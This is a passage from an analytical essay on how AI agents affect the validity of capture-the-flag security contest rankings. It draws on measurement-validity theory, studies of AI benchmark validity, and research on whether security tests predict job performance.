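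Exceptions included a cryptography challenge that 63% of the human teams but only 33% of the agents solved, and a logic challenge that 44% of the teams and 92% of the agents solved. With 12 closely related agents, a few reversals could occur by chance. The gaps between agents and humans in each category also look larger than they are, because the study adds up the differences across challenges. The agents' 55.62-point lead in the "other" category averages about 11 points per challenge, and their 10.47-point deficit in reverse engineering averages about 3.5.

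Small gaps can still decide who ranks higher, depending on the mix of challenges. The agents solved 33% of all challenges on average, against 25% for the human teams, but on the three reverse engineering challenges people led by 20% to 17%. A contest with more of those would have favoured people, even with no change in anyone's skill. Sühr and colleagues make the same point about MMLU, a well-known AI benchmark with 303 chemistry questions and 1,763 law questions, where a simple average favours models that are good at law.

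Observations from live contests suggest where the order of difficulty differs between people and models. Macaulay and colleagues report that large codebases exhaust people but not models, and that models are unexpectedly strong at attacking web browsers, one of the hardest tasks for people, because they can train on so much published research. At Insomni'hack, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges using AI. The other three included a video game on a physical console and a challenge that required players to talk the organisers into something. At the DiceCTF qualifier, however, the only binary exploitation challenge that models failed was also the hardest in its category.

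Difficulty for an AI also depends on the software around the model. Palisade's own agents solved only five, three and two of the 62 challenges at Cyber Apocalypse. About two thirds of the challenges required interaction with external machines, which Palisade hadn't designed its software to handle. If a developer added that support, challenges that had looked hard for AI would become easier even though the model hadn't changed.

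Ranking entrants by time produces yet another order. *AIRTBench* (2025) tested models on challenges about attacking AI systems, for which it also had human results. On one challenge, 82% of people succeeded but took 41.6 hours on average, while successful models took between 0.4 and 1.4 minutes. The human times are probably elapsed time rather than hours of work, since some averages exceed 2,000 hours. Even so, a challenge that most people solve can take them a long time, which matters when a contest breaks ties by time.

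Research on school and university tests finds a similar partial match. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests. On a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* applied the item-level test described above to human learners and six chatbots, on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. Subject experts then examined the flagged questions for features that made them unusually easy or hard for AI.

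One alternative is to give up the single scale. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model by Gor and colleagues that estimates several skills at once from the answers of 155 people and about 70 AI systems. The model can represent an agent that is better than a person at one kind of item and worse at another. A scoreboard has to combine these skills into one total, and the organisers' choice of challenges determines how much each skill counts.

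All these comparisons depend on AI systems failing some of the items. If nearly every system solves everything, their results can't be used to rank the items by difficulty and compare that ranking with the human one. The newest model used by the agents in the university contest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. With stronger systems, there might have been much less to compare.

### Ranks from 2021 and 2026

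A player who came 40th in 2021 and another who came 40th in 2026 beat different people on different challenges. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that in item response theory, changing either the test-takers or the items may change all the estimated parameters. Both changed in CTFs between these two years, and AI also changed how entrants solve the challenges.

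AI can change a person's rank a lot without changing their skill. With ability scaled as before, a person at θ = 2 is ahead of about 98% of an unaided field. Five years later, the same person enters without AI and would still solve 17.15 of the twenty challenges on average, but an average entrant with an AI at q = 0.9 would solve 18.93. If most of the field has such help, the unaided person will finish in the lower half.

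Repeating some of the 2021 challenges in 2026 would not by itself solve the problem. Shared items can link two tests only if they work the same way for both groups. AI would make an old challenge easier for a person of the same ability, and published solutions would make it easier still. The higher solve rate would then look like a rise in human ability.

The link would be sound if both groups solved the shared challenges without AI and without having seen the solutions. Organisers can still arrange that for future contests by keeping some challenges secret and reusing them under supervision. For 2021 they have only the old scoreboards and the published challenges, so a 2021 rank is comparable with other ranks in the same contest, but not directly with a 2026 rank.

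## From a rank to a claim about skill: what construct validity requires

If AI can lower a player's rank without changing the player's skill, rank alone doesn't show how skilled a player is. Calling a high-ranked player skilled therefore takes an argument, and theories of validity set out what that argument needs. The definition of validity given earlier comes from the testing standards of three American professional associations. As Shepard (2016) notes in *Evaluating test validity*, those standards also tie the interpretation of scores to a proposed use. Theorists disagree about what the evidence for validity has to show.

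### Four accounts of validity

Researchers can check a test meant to predict grades by comparing its scores with the grades. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) dealt with attributes such as anxiety, for which no single outcome can serve as that check. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a set of expected relations that connects it to other attributes and to what people can observe.

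In one of their invented examples, students' scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when a tester tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure a tendency to anxiety or academic ambition. Anxiety is favoured because the scores also correlate 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and hardly at all with the students' career aims.

A network for security skill might predict that high-ranked players can explain their solutions, find flaws in unfamiliar programs and score higher after a good course. If such predictions kept failing, the claim that the ranking measures security skill would fail too. Cronbach and Meehl also recommended watching people take the test. One researcher who did this found that a Navy aptitude test drew on two abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning.

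*Validity* (Messick, 1987) argued that construct validity is the only type of validity, and that it covers how people interpret and use scores. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) names two main threats to it. Construct under-representation means that a test leaves out important parts of the construct. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct affects the scores. It can make a test too hard for some people, as when a science test requires a lot of reading, or too easy for others, as when a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test. AI help makes a test of unaided skill too easy in the same way.

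Messick also wants evidence that test-takers use the mental processes the test is meant to sample. Testers can get this evidence by asking them to think aloud. Harm done by a test counts against its validity if either of the two threats caused it. If the test measures accurately and people still dislike the results, Messick treats that as a problem of social policy.

Kane's *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990) observed that testers had plenty of guidance on collecting each kind of evidence, but much less on which kinds a particular case needs. Kane proposed spelling out the intended interpretation and looking for evidence that fits its details. Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) treats the interpretation as a chain of inferences, which Brennan's *Commentary* (2013) lists as scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision rules. Strong evidence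 for one inference doesn't make up for weak evidence for another.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, propose a much simpler definition, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. *Validity and Truth*, by the same authors, calls a test valid if the statement that its scores measure the attribute is true. On this view, a test can be valid before anyone has gathered evidence that it is, and a well-documented argument for a test's validity can still be wrong.

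### The argument behind a CTF ranking

Kane's approach is the easiest to apply to a scoreboard, because it shows which part of the argument AI affects. An employer who hires on the strength of a CTF rank relies on four inferences:

| Inference | Claim about the entrant | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The flag shows that the entrant solved the challenge | Nobody and nothing else did the solving |
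| Generalisation | The entrant would do about as well on other challenges of these kinds | The board is a fair sample of such challenges |
| Extrapolation | Doing well in contests carries over to security work | The work calls for the same skills |
| Decision | The rank is a good enough reason to hire | The benefits outweigh the cost of the mistakes |

Before AI, scoring was the strongest of the four. A team that submitted a flag had usually found it, unless another team had leaked it. The flag was therefore evidence that someone on the team could solve the challenge, even if it didn't show who. That inference fails when an agent can find and submit the flag. Macaulay and colleagues describe a live head-to-head event at which an autonomous solver submitted the flag before its player realised he had won.

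If a team declares its AI, readers can change the claim to "this team and its agent solved the challenge", which is still true. If the team says nothing, readers can't tell which claim the flag supports, even on a board with no ceiling. Suppose half the entrants are skilled and would each solve a certain challenge 40% of the time alone, while the rest are novices who would solve it 5% of the time. Everyone then secretly adds an AI that solves it half the time. Under the earlier formula, in which a team succeeds if either the person or the AI does, skilled entrants succeed 70% of the time and novices 52.5%.

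A board of such challenges would have hardly any perfect scores. Yet capturing a flag raises the chance that an entrant is skilled from 50% to only 57% with AI, compared with 89% without it. With AI, only about 37% of the flags would come from entrants who could have solved the challenge without it. Harder challenges would fix this only if they stopped the AI much more often than skilled people.

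Generalisation was already weaker before AI. Messick points out that a test made of long tasks has time for only a few, so testers have to trade depth against coverage. A CTF has the same problem, since one challenge can take all night and a small group of organisers may have written all of them. Results from several events help, but results achieved with AI generalise only to contests where the entrant has an equally good agent, and mostly to challenges similar to those the model has already been exposed to. Macaulay and colleagues found that web challenges that had resisted AI stopped doing so once someone published a solution.

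There is a plausible case for extrapolating from competition results to job skill, whatever the evidence on job performance. Challenge authors often start from a real flaw they found in working software and rebuild it so that others can learn to exploit it. A player who solves the challenge by hand may recognise the same kind of flaw in another product. If an AI solved it, the result carries over only to jobs where the person can use a similar AI on the employer's systems.

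Even then, contests reward different things from work. A CTF platform rejects a wrong flag immediately and usually lets the agent try again, whereas a wrong answer at work may go unnoticed for months. Macaulay and colleagues describe a challenge about ship movements in which an AI assistant confidently reconstructed the wrong route. The player discovered the mistake only by returning to the raw data and calculating the distances by hand. An employer would value that habit of checking, but CTF scores barely measure it.

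Two links can also each be sound but fail to support a conclusion together. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that evaluators often connect studies because both use the same term, such as "legal reasoning", even though they tested different things. An employer could make this mistake with "CTF performance". A good study from 2019 might show that contest scores predicted how well analysts worked, and good evidence from 2026 might show that a team's results are repeatable. But the 2019 study would be about people working largely without AI agents, and the 2026 evidence about people working with them, so the employer could not combine the two to predict how well the 2026 team's members work.

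According to the abstract of Kane's 2013 article, evidence for an interpretation does not justify a use based on it, and rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation. A ranking might correctly identify the best all-round team and still be a poor way to hire a reverse engineer, because points from cryptography can make up for a weakness in reverse engineering. Messick makes this objection to Kane's example of a mathematics placement test, where strength in some algebra skills can hide weakness in others in the total score.

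AI adds two kinds of hiring mistakes. An employer may interview someone whose agent found the flags, and may pass over a better candidate who worked by hand and ranked lower. For Messick, the rejected candidate's loss would count against the ranking's validity because AI help, which is unrelated to unaided skill, caused it.

### A ranking that follows skill without measuring it

The four accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same scoreboard. Suppose 100 people, half of them skilled, compete alone and leave every challenge to an agent. A strong agent solves 18 of 20 challenges and a weak one solves 12, whoever runs it. A wealthy university club trains its members well and also buys them the strong agent, so 40 of the 50 skilled players have it, compared with 10 of the other 50.

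In the top half of this scoreboard, 80% of players are skilled, and the correlation between skill and score is 0.6. A recruiter will do much better picking from the top half than picking at random. Under Kane's approach, the modest claim that a top-half player is probably skilled has good support, as long as the club keeps both its training and budget. The stronger claim that these players found the flaws themselves fails at the scoring step.

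For Borsboom and colleagues, the contest is not a valid measure of skill, because a skilled player who forgot everything overnight would still get the same score. Messick would also object, because players never go through the mental processes the challenges are supposed to sample.

Cronbach and Meehl would accept the correlation as one piece of support and look for more, for example by checking what happens when everyone gets the strong agent. But their rough method of quantifying validity would mislead here. They suggest that if a test correlates 0.60 with another relevant measure, at least 36% of the variation in its scores (0.60 squared) tentatively reflects the construct. In this contest, skill produces none of the variation. The club produces the correlation by improving both its members' skill and their agents. Cronbach and Meehl call such estimates tentative because two measures may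 share something irrelevant, as they do to an extreme degree here.

The verdicts can also go the other way. In the earlier example of an AI that solves 90% of challenges, a person's skill still affects the score, but only a tenth as much as it would without AI. This meets both of Borsboom and colleagues' conditions, so the contest is a valid measure of skill, but it is too imprecise to help an employer choose between two candidates. Borsboom and colleagues also leave out the consequences of using a test, which Messick and Kane include.

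For CTFs, the causal account is more useful as a warning, because a correlation that depends on who owns the best agent can disappear in a month if the price of that agent falls. Kane's steps are more useful for working out which claims still hold.

### Which skill a contest is meant to measure

So far the construct has been unaided skill, but not everyone accepts that choice. Cronbach and Meehl thought that people who use a construct have to agree on roughly the same network before they can validate a test together. If one person takes aggressiveness to mean physical attacks and another includes repressed hostility, the evidence that convinces one of them that a test works may convince the other that it doesn't. People who argue about AI in CTFs are often in this position, because they have at least three constructs in mind:

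| Construct | What AI help is | Evidence against the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided skill | Irrelevant help | High-ranked players do no better than others under supervision without AI |
| Skill with tools | Part of the skill | High-ranked players do no better than others on new problems with the usual tools |
| Skill at directing AI | The means by which players show the skill | High-ranked players get no more than others from the same agents and budget |

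The scores can't show which construct is right. Messick gives the example of explaining mathematical ideas clearly, which is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but part of a broader construct that American mathematics teachers call mathematical power. Whichever construct the organisers choose, the scores will also reflect something outside it. If they choose skill at directing AI, for example, a player who solves a challenge by hand gets points for a different skill.

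Macaulay and colleagues blame most of the dispute over AI on organisers' failure to state what their contests are for. Their study, at the University of Warwick, combined published tests of AI models with observation of live contests in the 2025–26 season, public discussions on forums such as Reddit and Discord, and three interviews. The researchers compete and run a student society's competition programme, so they know the contests well but have a stake in them.

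Macaulay and colleagues found five recurring positions in the public discussions. Some players see AI as one more tool. Others call it cheating, because a flag means something only if a person did the core thinking. Some accept AI for explaining known material but not for reasoning through something new, or at beginners' events but not at qualifiers. Others object only to the secrecy, and would ask every team to disclose its AI use after the contest. Still others worry that contests now go to whoever can pay for the strongest model. Macaulay and colleagues argue that people who hold these positions are answering slightly different questions, which is partly why the argument continues.

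In the interviews, "Elmer", the cryptography player who found the early solve counts demotivating, objects to agents but not to using AI to look things up. He thinks a CTF should be about learning first. At an event for younger players, he saw organisers provide a restricted model that could explain concepts but not solve challenges. Many teams tried to make it solve them anyway, failed and gave up without attempting the challenges themselves.

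"Jammy", who has competed for several years, now plays mostly to qualify for finals and uses AI extensively. He had planned to learn cryptography but found he didn't need to because the model could do it all. "Hani", who designs challenges and advises on AI rules, compares banning AI to banning calculators, and players had to write prompts for an AI in one of his most popular challenges. But he worries that beginners skip the dull hours that build deep understanding. He also reports that senior players have told organisers they won't compete unless AI is banned.

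When asked what to do, all three interviewees came back to the purpose of the contest. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because they selected themselves and one had seen an outline of the study's argument beforehand. The argument doesn't depend on the interviews, though. If a contest rewards only points and its organisers stay silent about AI, players who want to win will use whatever gets the most points, and anyone who holds back in order to learn will fall behind. Macaulay and colleagues also point to contests between autonomous AI systems, such as the one held at DEF CON. Nobody there complains that a competitor used AI, because the organisers say openly that they are testing machines.

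Organisers need to state the construct as well as the purpose, because a declared purpose would still leave some of the quarrel unresolved. Two organisers might both want to find people worth hiring, but one might test them with AI because they will have it at work, while the other tests them without it to see whether they can catch its mistakes. Stating the construct doesn't ensure that the scoring step is sound, since an online contest can announce that it measures unaided skill and still award points for flags that agents found.

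### Whether AI is just another tool

People who see AI as one more tool have a strong argument. CTF players have always used tools. In 2012 it helped to know the right debugger plugin, in 2018 it helped to know where to find a published solution, and now it helps to write a good prompt. Attackers and defenders both use AI in their work, so a contest that bans it leaves out an important part of the job, a flaw Messick calls construct under-representation. On this view, unaided skill is an artificial construct that matters only in exams.

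Macaulay and colleagues reply that earlier tools left the reasoning to the player. Players have long used z3, which finds values that satisfy a set of conditions, and angr, which explores the paths a program can take. But they still had to find the flaw, choose the tool, interpret its output and combine the results into an attack. An agent can do all of that, so the player may be left checking its output or doing nothing.

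The distinction is less clear than this suggests. RsaCtfTool, which the study also counts among the earlier tools, tries a list of known attacks on weak RSA encryption keys. A beginner could sometimes use it to get a flag without knowing which attack had worked. But it helped with only one narrow kind of challenge, and organisers could write the other challenges without worrying about it.

Hani compares AI with calculators, whose effect on an exam depends on what the exam tests. In an algebra exam, calculators save time and the better students still get better marks. In an arithmetic exam, calculators let nearly everyone get nearly everything right, so the marks no longer show who can do arithmetic. For today's agents, many Jeopardy challenges are like the arithmetic exam. The argument that AI is a tool can therefore justify allowing it and creating new contests in which people with the same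 agents get different results, but it can't justify reading a 2026 rank the way people read one from 2018.

### How AI researchers test their own benchmarks

AI researchers have begun to use the same ideas to ask whether benchmarks measure what their names suggest. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed language model benchmarks published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They used keywords and an AI model to narrow 46,114 papers to 522. Then 29 experts selected 445 for full review and recorded how each benchmark defined, sampled and scored what it was meant to measure.

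About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 81% scored at least some answers by checking for an exact match, as a CTF platform does with flags, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Just over half offered evidence of construct validity, but the bar was low. A paper could meet it by suggesting that its benchmark's design captured what users wanted.

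These percentages are approximate because agreement was only moderate when a second reviewer read 46 of the papers (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Psychologists don't always validate their measures well either. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's programme, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

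Bean and colleagues recommend separately testing any ability that a benchmark requires but isn't meant to measure. If a reasoning benchmark also requires general knowledge, for example, evaluators should first check whether the model has that knowledge. A CTF organiser could do something similar by running an agent alone on the challenges before the contest. Flags the agent finds would be weak evidence of a person's skill.

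For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities such as reasoning and 39 of safety. Benchmarks of the same thing should rank the models similarly (convergent validity), and benchmarks of different things should rank them less similarly (discriminant validity). To test this, the researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured and calculated how well the rankings agreed within and between groups. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four whose results depended too much on answer formatting, which left 48.

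Safety benchmarks often failed to converge. Two bias benchmarks, for instance, could rank the models quite differently. The capability benchmarks agreed too broadly, with a reasoning benchmark often matching a knowledge benchmark as closely as it matched another reasoning benchmark.

A test on the individual answers confirmed this. It checked whether predictions improved when each model had a separate ability for each benchmark instead of one ability for both. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, less than the 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The method can detect a real difference, since separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.062 when benchmarks of refusing harmful requests were paired with benchmarks of refusing too much.

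Scoring format also affected how closely benchmarks agreed. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format raised agreement about twice as much as measuring the same thing did (0.275 against 0.138). When scored for accuracy, BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, agreed more with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

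A concept such as bias may have several parts that vary independently, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. They also didn't adjust for general ability, so the capability benchmarks could all agree just because some models are better at everything.

Researchers could use that problem to study CTFs without knowing who used AI. A strong cryptographer used to have no particular advantage in binary exploitation, but an agent that solves most challenges in both categories will raise a team's score in both. If agents now solve many of the challenges, category rankings should agree more closely in 2026 than in 2021. Organisers could check this from their logs, using contests with few perfect scores because a ceiling would hide some of the agreement. Rankings might also agree more closely because teams have recruited a more balanced set of players. In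 either case, a high cryptography score would no longer help an employer identify a cryptographer.

Agreement between online contests would be much less informative, because it can result from players using the same AI agents in each, just as a shared scoring format makes benchmarks agree. Evidence about unaided skill has to come from a different kind of test, such as an interview in which players explain how they found the flaw.

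## What capture-the-flag contests leave out

An interview can also test abilities that no flag requires, such as explaining a flaw to the person who has to pay for the repair. Messick calls this kind of omission construct under-representation. Harder challenges of the same kind would raise a low ceiling but would not correct the omission. A board of twenty very hard cryptography challenges could separate the best teams in the world and still not show whether anyone on them can find a flaw in a website.

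A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose a job draws equally on four skills, each of which correlates 0.3 with each of the others, and a contest measures one of them perfectly. The correlation between contest scores and overall ability at the job is then

(1 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ √(4 + 12 × 0.3) = 0.69

The contest would account for a little under half of the differences in how well people perform at work, and adding more challenges of the same kind could not raise that share.

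Whether a contest leaves anything out depends on what its results are used to claim. A contest designed to test cryptography doesn't need to test report writing. The omission matters when an employer treats the result as evidence of how well someone would do a job, which is the extrapolation step in Kane's chain of inferences.

### Contests and security work

The job most like a CTF is penetration testing, in which a client pays specialists to attack its systems and report what they find. Include Security, a penetration testing firm, compared the two in April 2026. A CTF challenge has one target and usually an intended route to it, whereas a penetration tester searches a large system for many possible faults without knowing which parts contain any. A challenge might be a web application with a handful of pages or a 200-line encryption scheme, while a client's code can be millions of lines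 long, and the tester can't run some of it.

Testers also have no platform that checks their answers. A tester who finds that anyone can read a company's data has to work out whether the company meant to publish it. The tester then has to explain the flaw, rate its severity and persuade the client that it matters, whereas in a CTF a written explanation is usually optional. Mistakes also have worse consequences, because a tester who strays outside the agreed systems can do serious damage, while a player who breaks the rules may be disqualified.

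Include Security has a commercial interest in showing that its work is harder to automate than a contest, but the differences are real and help explain AI's effect on the rankings. Clear goals, small programs and instant feedback suit AI agents well, so contests concentrate on the part of the job that agents took over first. Jeopardy-style contests hardly test handling false alarms, staying within scope or understanding a client's business, all of which the firm believed still needed human judgement as of April 2026.

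Other security jobs have less in common with a CTF. *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022), a study of a selection test for the Swedish Armed Forces, summarises an analysis by Coovert and colleagues of cyber-related occupations in O*NET, an American database of jobs. The analysis found 19 relevant abilities, and those ranked as important included understanding and producing speech and writing, noticing problems, reasoning and putting information in order. Contests demand a lot of reasoning, but most don't require players to write or speak to a client.

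The same researchers asked a panel of experts which abilities mattered most for roles in the US military. The panel ranked attention to detail and analytical thinking near the top, and originality, mathematical reasoning and emotional intelligence at the bottom. Hard cryptography challenges depend heavily on originality and mathematical reasoning, so a contest can give some abilities too much weight as well as leave others out.

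The low rating for emotional intelligence is hard to reconcile with *The Future Cybersecurity Workforce* (2018), a review that argues that security staff need social intelligence, teamwork and strong communication as well as technical skill. The review also acknowledges that researchers had done little work on exactly which attributes matter. Both lists rest largely on judgement about what the work requires, so neither shows how much it matters when a contest leaves an ability out.

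Defence is the clearest omission. Many security staff spend their time watching logs, sorting real alerts from false ones and containing break-ins. CTFtime's *BSidesSF CTF 2026* (2026) lists cryptography, forensics, web, mobile and binary exploitation challenges for one contest. Forensics is the closest of these to defensive work, but players usually examine the traces of an attack that is already over. Attack/defence contests, where teams must keep their own services running, cover more defensive work.

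### Whether security tests predict performance

An employer may not mind what a contest leaves out if its scores still predict good work. Personnel research gives some reason to think they might. In a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, which the Swedish study cites, tests that sample the work itself had the highest correlation with ratings of job performance, 0.54, just ahead of tests of general mental ability at 0.51. But a CTF counts as a work sample only as far as its challenges resemble the work.

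The most direct evidence comes from GAMBiT, an American research project on how attackers think. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) examines how well the project's CTF test, "Cedar Bunny", predicted performance in a simulated break-in. The project screened 269 people. Beltz, Chen and colleagues report in *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) that 148 of them took the skills test, 100 passed and 61 completed the experiment.

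Each participant spent two eight-hour days attacking a copy of a small company's network with 38 virtual machines, 13 of which formed the route to the most protected targets. The task was broader than a Jeopardy-style contest. Participants had open-ended objectives that changed every four hours, were forbidden to touch parts of the network, and had to write notes and hourly reports (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025, *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments*). However, the screening study compared test scores with progress through the network, so participants got no credit for clear reports.

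The rank correlation between test score and progress was 0.344, so the two rankings shared about 12% of their variation. People who held the OSCP, a professional certificate in penetration testing, scored higher on the test and also got further into the network. An employer who already knows who holds the certificate therefore needs to know how much the test adds to that information.

The researchers measured how much the test improved predictions of progress beyond the certificate alone, which psychologists call incremental validity. Together, the certificate and the test explained 5.2 percentage points more of the variation in progress than the certificate alone. That is a small gain for an employer choosing among certificate holders, but the researchers consider the test useful mainly for finding capable people who have no certificate.

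With 61 participants, even the basic correlation is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1, which would make the test nearly useless, to about 0.55, which would make it as good as the best methods in Schmidt and Hunter's review. The added 5.2 points would be statistically significant at the 5% level only if the certificate and test together explained at least a quarter of the variation in progress.

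Two things also suggest that 0.344 is too low. In two of the three rounds, which included 41 of the 61 participants, the researchers planted decoys such as misleading files and fake administrator accounts. These slowed people down, adding differences in progress that a skills test couldn't predict. The range of skill was also restricted, because people who failed the test never entered the experiment, so it couldn't show whether they would have done badly.

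Statisticians can estimate what the correlation would have been without that selection. If r is the observed correlation, and u is the standard deviation of test scores in the full group divided by that in the selected group, then

corrected correlation = ru ÷ √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores among everyone who took the GAMBiT test were, say, 1.5 times as spread out as among those who completed the experiment, the correlation would rise from 0.344 to about 0.48. This assumes that score and progress are related in the same way for people who failed and people who passed, and that only the test decided who took part. The second assumption is doubtful, because 39 people passed but didn't complete the experiment.

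Kim, Carney and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics*, looked at which attack techniques 33 of the participants used. The skills test had helped sort people into expert and open divisions, but a person's division did not predict how many techniques they used. Kim and colleagues suggest that, among skilled people, habits of thought may influence tactics more than experience does. Their statistical model gives that claim little support, because it tested only whether experts used more techniques in total, not whether they used different ones. The counts also came from intrusion detection alerts, and a skilled attacker might set off fewer.

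The Swedish study examined the Cyber Test for Future Soldiers (CTFS), which is a three-hour multiple-choice test of computer knowledge and reasoning rather than a contest. In 2020, 62 conscripts took it. The armed forces chose 30 of them for the training, partly on their results, and 27 completed it. Among them, CTFS scores had a correlation of 0.52 with average course marks, compared with only 0.22 for I-prov 2000, the general ability test that Swedish conscripts already take.

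Restriction of range was severe, because all 62 candidates had done very well on I-prov 2000. Its scores were 2.25 times as spread out in the whole conscript population as among the 27, and correcting for this with the formula above raises its correlation from 0.22 to 0.45. Nobody knows the right ratio for CTFS, since only the 62 candidates took it. Using a cautious ratio of 1.17 for CTFS, the paper estimates that I-prov 2000 alone explains 20% of the variation in marks, and the two tests together explain 34%.

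More generous assumptions give much larger figures, but these are not quite consistent. At a ratio of 2.25, the paper attributes 66% of the variation to CTFS alone, yet its highest correlation for both tests together is 0.74, equivalent to only 55% of the variation, and adding a second test can't reduce the share explained. Sampling error is also large. The 95% interval for the uncorrected correlation of 0.52 runs from about 0.17 to 0.75, so the study supports little more than the conclusion that CTFS probably helps.

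This evidence is also weak support for CTFs in particular. The reasoning half of CTFS correlated 0.61 with course marks, but the computer knowledge half, which is closer to what contests demand, correlated only 0.12. According to the paper, the marks came from academic courses that reward general intelligence, and technical knowledge might predict performance in exercises better. Even a good test can add little to the prediction. In an older study, the US Air Force's Cyber Test correlated 0.64 with students' grades, but a general aptitude test correlated 0.73, and adding the Cyber Test improved the prediction by 0.05 at most.

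Course marks and simulated break-ins are both stand-ins for performance at work. The Swedish paper describes one study of actual job performance, in which Dreibelbis compared 12 measures with superiors' ratings of 139 people in security jobs. Conscientiousness and an interest in learning each correlated about 0.3 with the ratings, and problem-solving ability correlated nearly as strongly. Technical knowledge did not correlate significantly with them. Restriction of range may explain part of that, because employers had presumably rejected applicants who knew too little. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that the most technically skilled candidate will be the best employee.

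None of these studies can show what a contest rank earned with AI agents predicts. The Swedish conscripts took their test on paper under supervision, and the GAMBiT experiments ended in March 2025, before agents could solve most of the challenges in a Jeopardy-style contest.

### When only a few challenges separate the teams

AI can narrow what a contest tests even if the organisers don't change the challenges. A challenge that every team solves adds the same number of points to every score, so it can affect the ranking only through a tie-break on time. The Swedish ability test had two such questions, which all 62 candidates answered correctly. Once AI agents solve most of the challenges, the ranking of the leading teams depends on the few that remain. Debono describes the effect as a flattened curve, in which even weak players start with high scores and extra skill makes little difference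 except at the very top.

At Insomni'hack, a Swiss contest held in March 2026, the top team solved 27 of 30 challenges with AI. The contest shows that what is left to test can be odd. One challenge was a console game, and another, Socializer, required players to manipulate the organisers in person. Macaulay and colleagues also describe a challenge of about eight gigabytes, which the organisers had to hand out physically because AI tools couldn't process it.

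Suppose several leading teams had all solved the other 27 challenges. If the last three were worth equal points, those teams could have only four different totals. The contest would have no ceiling effect as long as nobody solved all three, but it would rank the best teams by how well they could handle an awkward file, play a game and persuade strangers.

Three challenges also give a much less reliable result than thirty. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates what happens to reliability when a test keeps only a fraction k of its items:

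new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

If the full board had a reliability of 0.9, three challenges of the same kind would have a reliability of 0.47, and more than half of the variation in scores would be error. The formula assumes that the remaining challenges resemble the ones that dropped out. At Insomni'hack they plainly didn't, so the smaller test probably measured something different, and did so less precisely.

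The change in content had some value. Attackers do trick people into giving them access, and Jeopardy boards rarely test whether a player can do this or recognise it, so Socializer covered a piece of security work that the other 29 challenges may have missed. But the file size and the console made the challenges awkward for an agent without making them more like real security work. The account covers only the winner, so the 27 solved challenges may still have separated weaker teams.

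At BSidesSF in the same month, 16 teams solved every challenge, and each challenge had at least 25 solves, according to Include Security. A year earlier, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. The contest covered five categories, but only speed determined the order of those 16 teams.

### Which challenges resisted AI, and when

The list of challenges that AI can't solve changes quickly, and experienced people disagreed about it within a few months in 2026. Include Security collected views from the well-known team Organizers in April. *CTFs and AI* (2026), a post by an organiser of the Ph0wn contest, gave a short list in May. Macaulay and colleagues drew up the most detailed list around the middle of the year.

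| Date | Source | Challenges that resisted AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Include Security | Challenges that depend on guessing, attacks on symmetric ciphers, the internals of poorly documented software |
| May 2026 | *CTFs and AI* | Challenges cut off from any network, open-source intelligence (finding facts in public sources), reverse engineering and binary exploitation |
| Mid-2026 | Macaulay and colleagues | Advanced lattice and elliptic-curve cryptography, flaws in one application's business logic, race conditions (flaws that depend on the timing of events), the hardest attacks on operating system kernels |

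The lists conflict on binary exploitation. The Ph0wn organiser considered it one of the hardest categories for AI, but models had already solved nearly all the challenges of this type at the DiceCTF qualifier in March, and Include Security saw agents solve tough ones at BSidesSF. The conflict may arise because fewer than 30% of the Ph0wn players who gave feedback had a paid AI account, so a top team's AI might have solved challenges that theirs could not. The sources also disagree about guessing. The players Include Security asked thought it was hard for AI, while the Ph0wn organiser found AI usually better at it than people.

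Physical challenges seem harder to solve with AI, but organisers can weaken that protection by letting players work without the device. *Chain of Thought F***s everybody* (Apvrille and Cauquil, 2026) describes how this happened at Ph0wn in March 2026, where 200 participants shared a few devices. To shorten the queues, the organisers often supplied simulators or a censored copy of the device's software. Players gave these to an AI, developed an attack and then adapted it to the real hardware. One team used AI to find a flaw that the organisers hadn't intended, and solved the challenge without understanding it.

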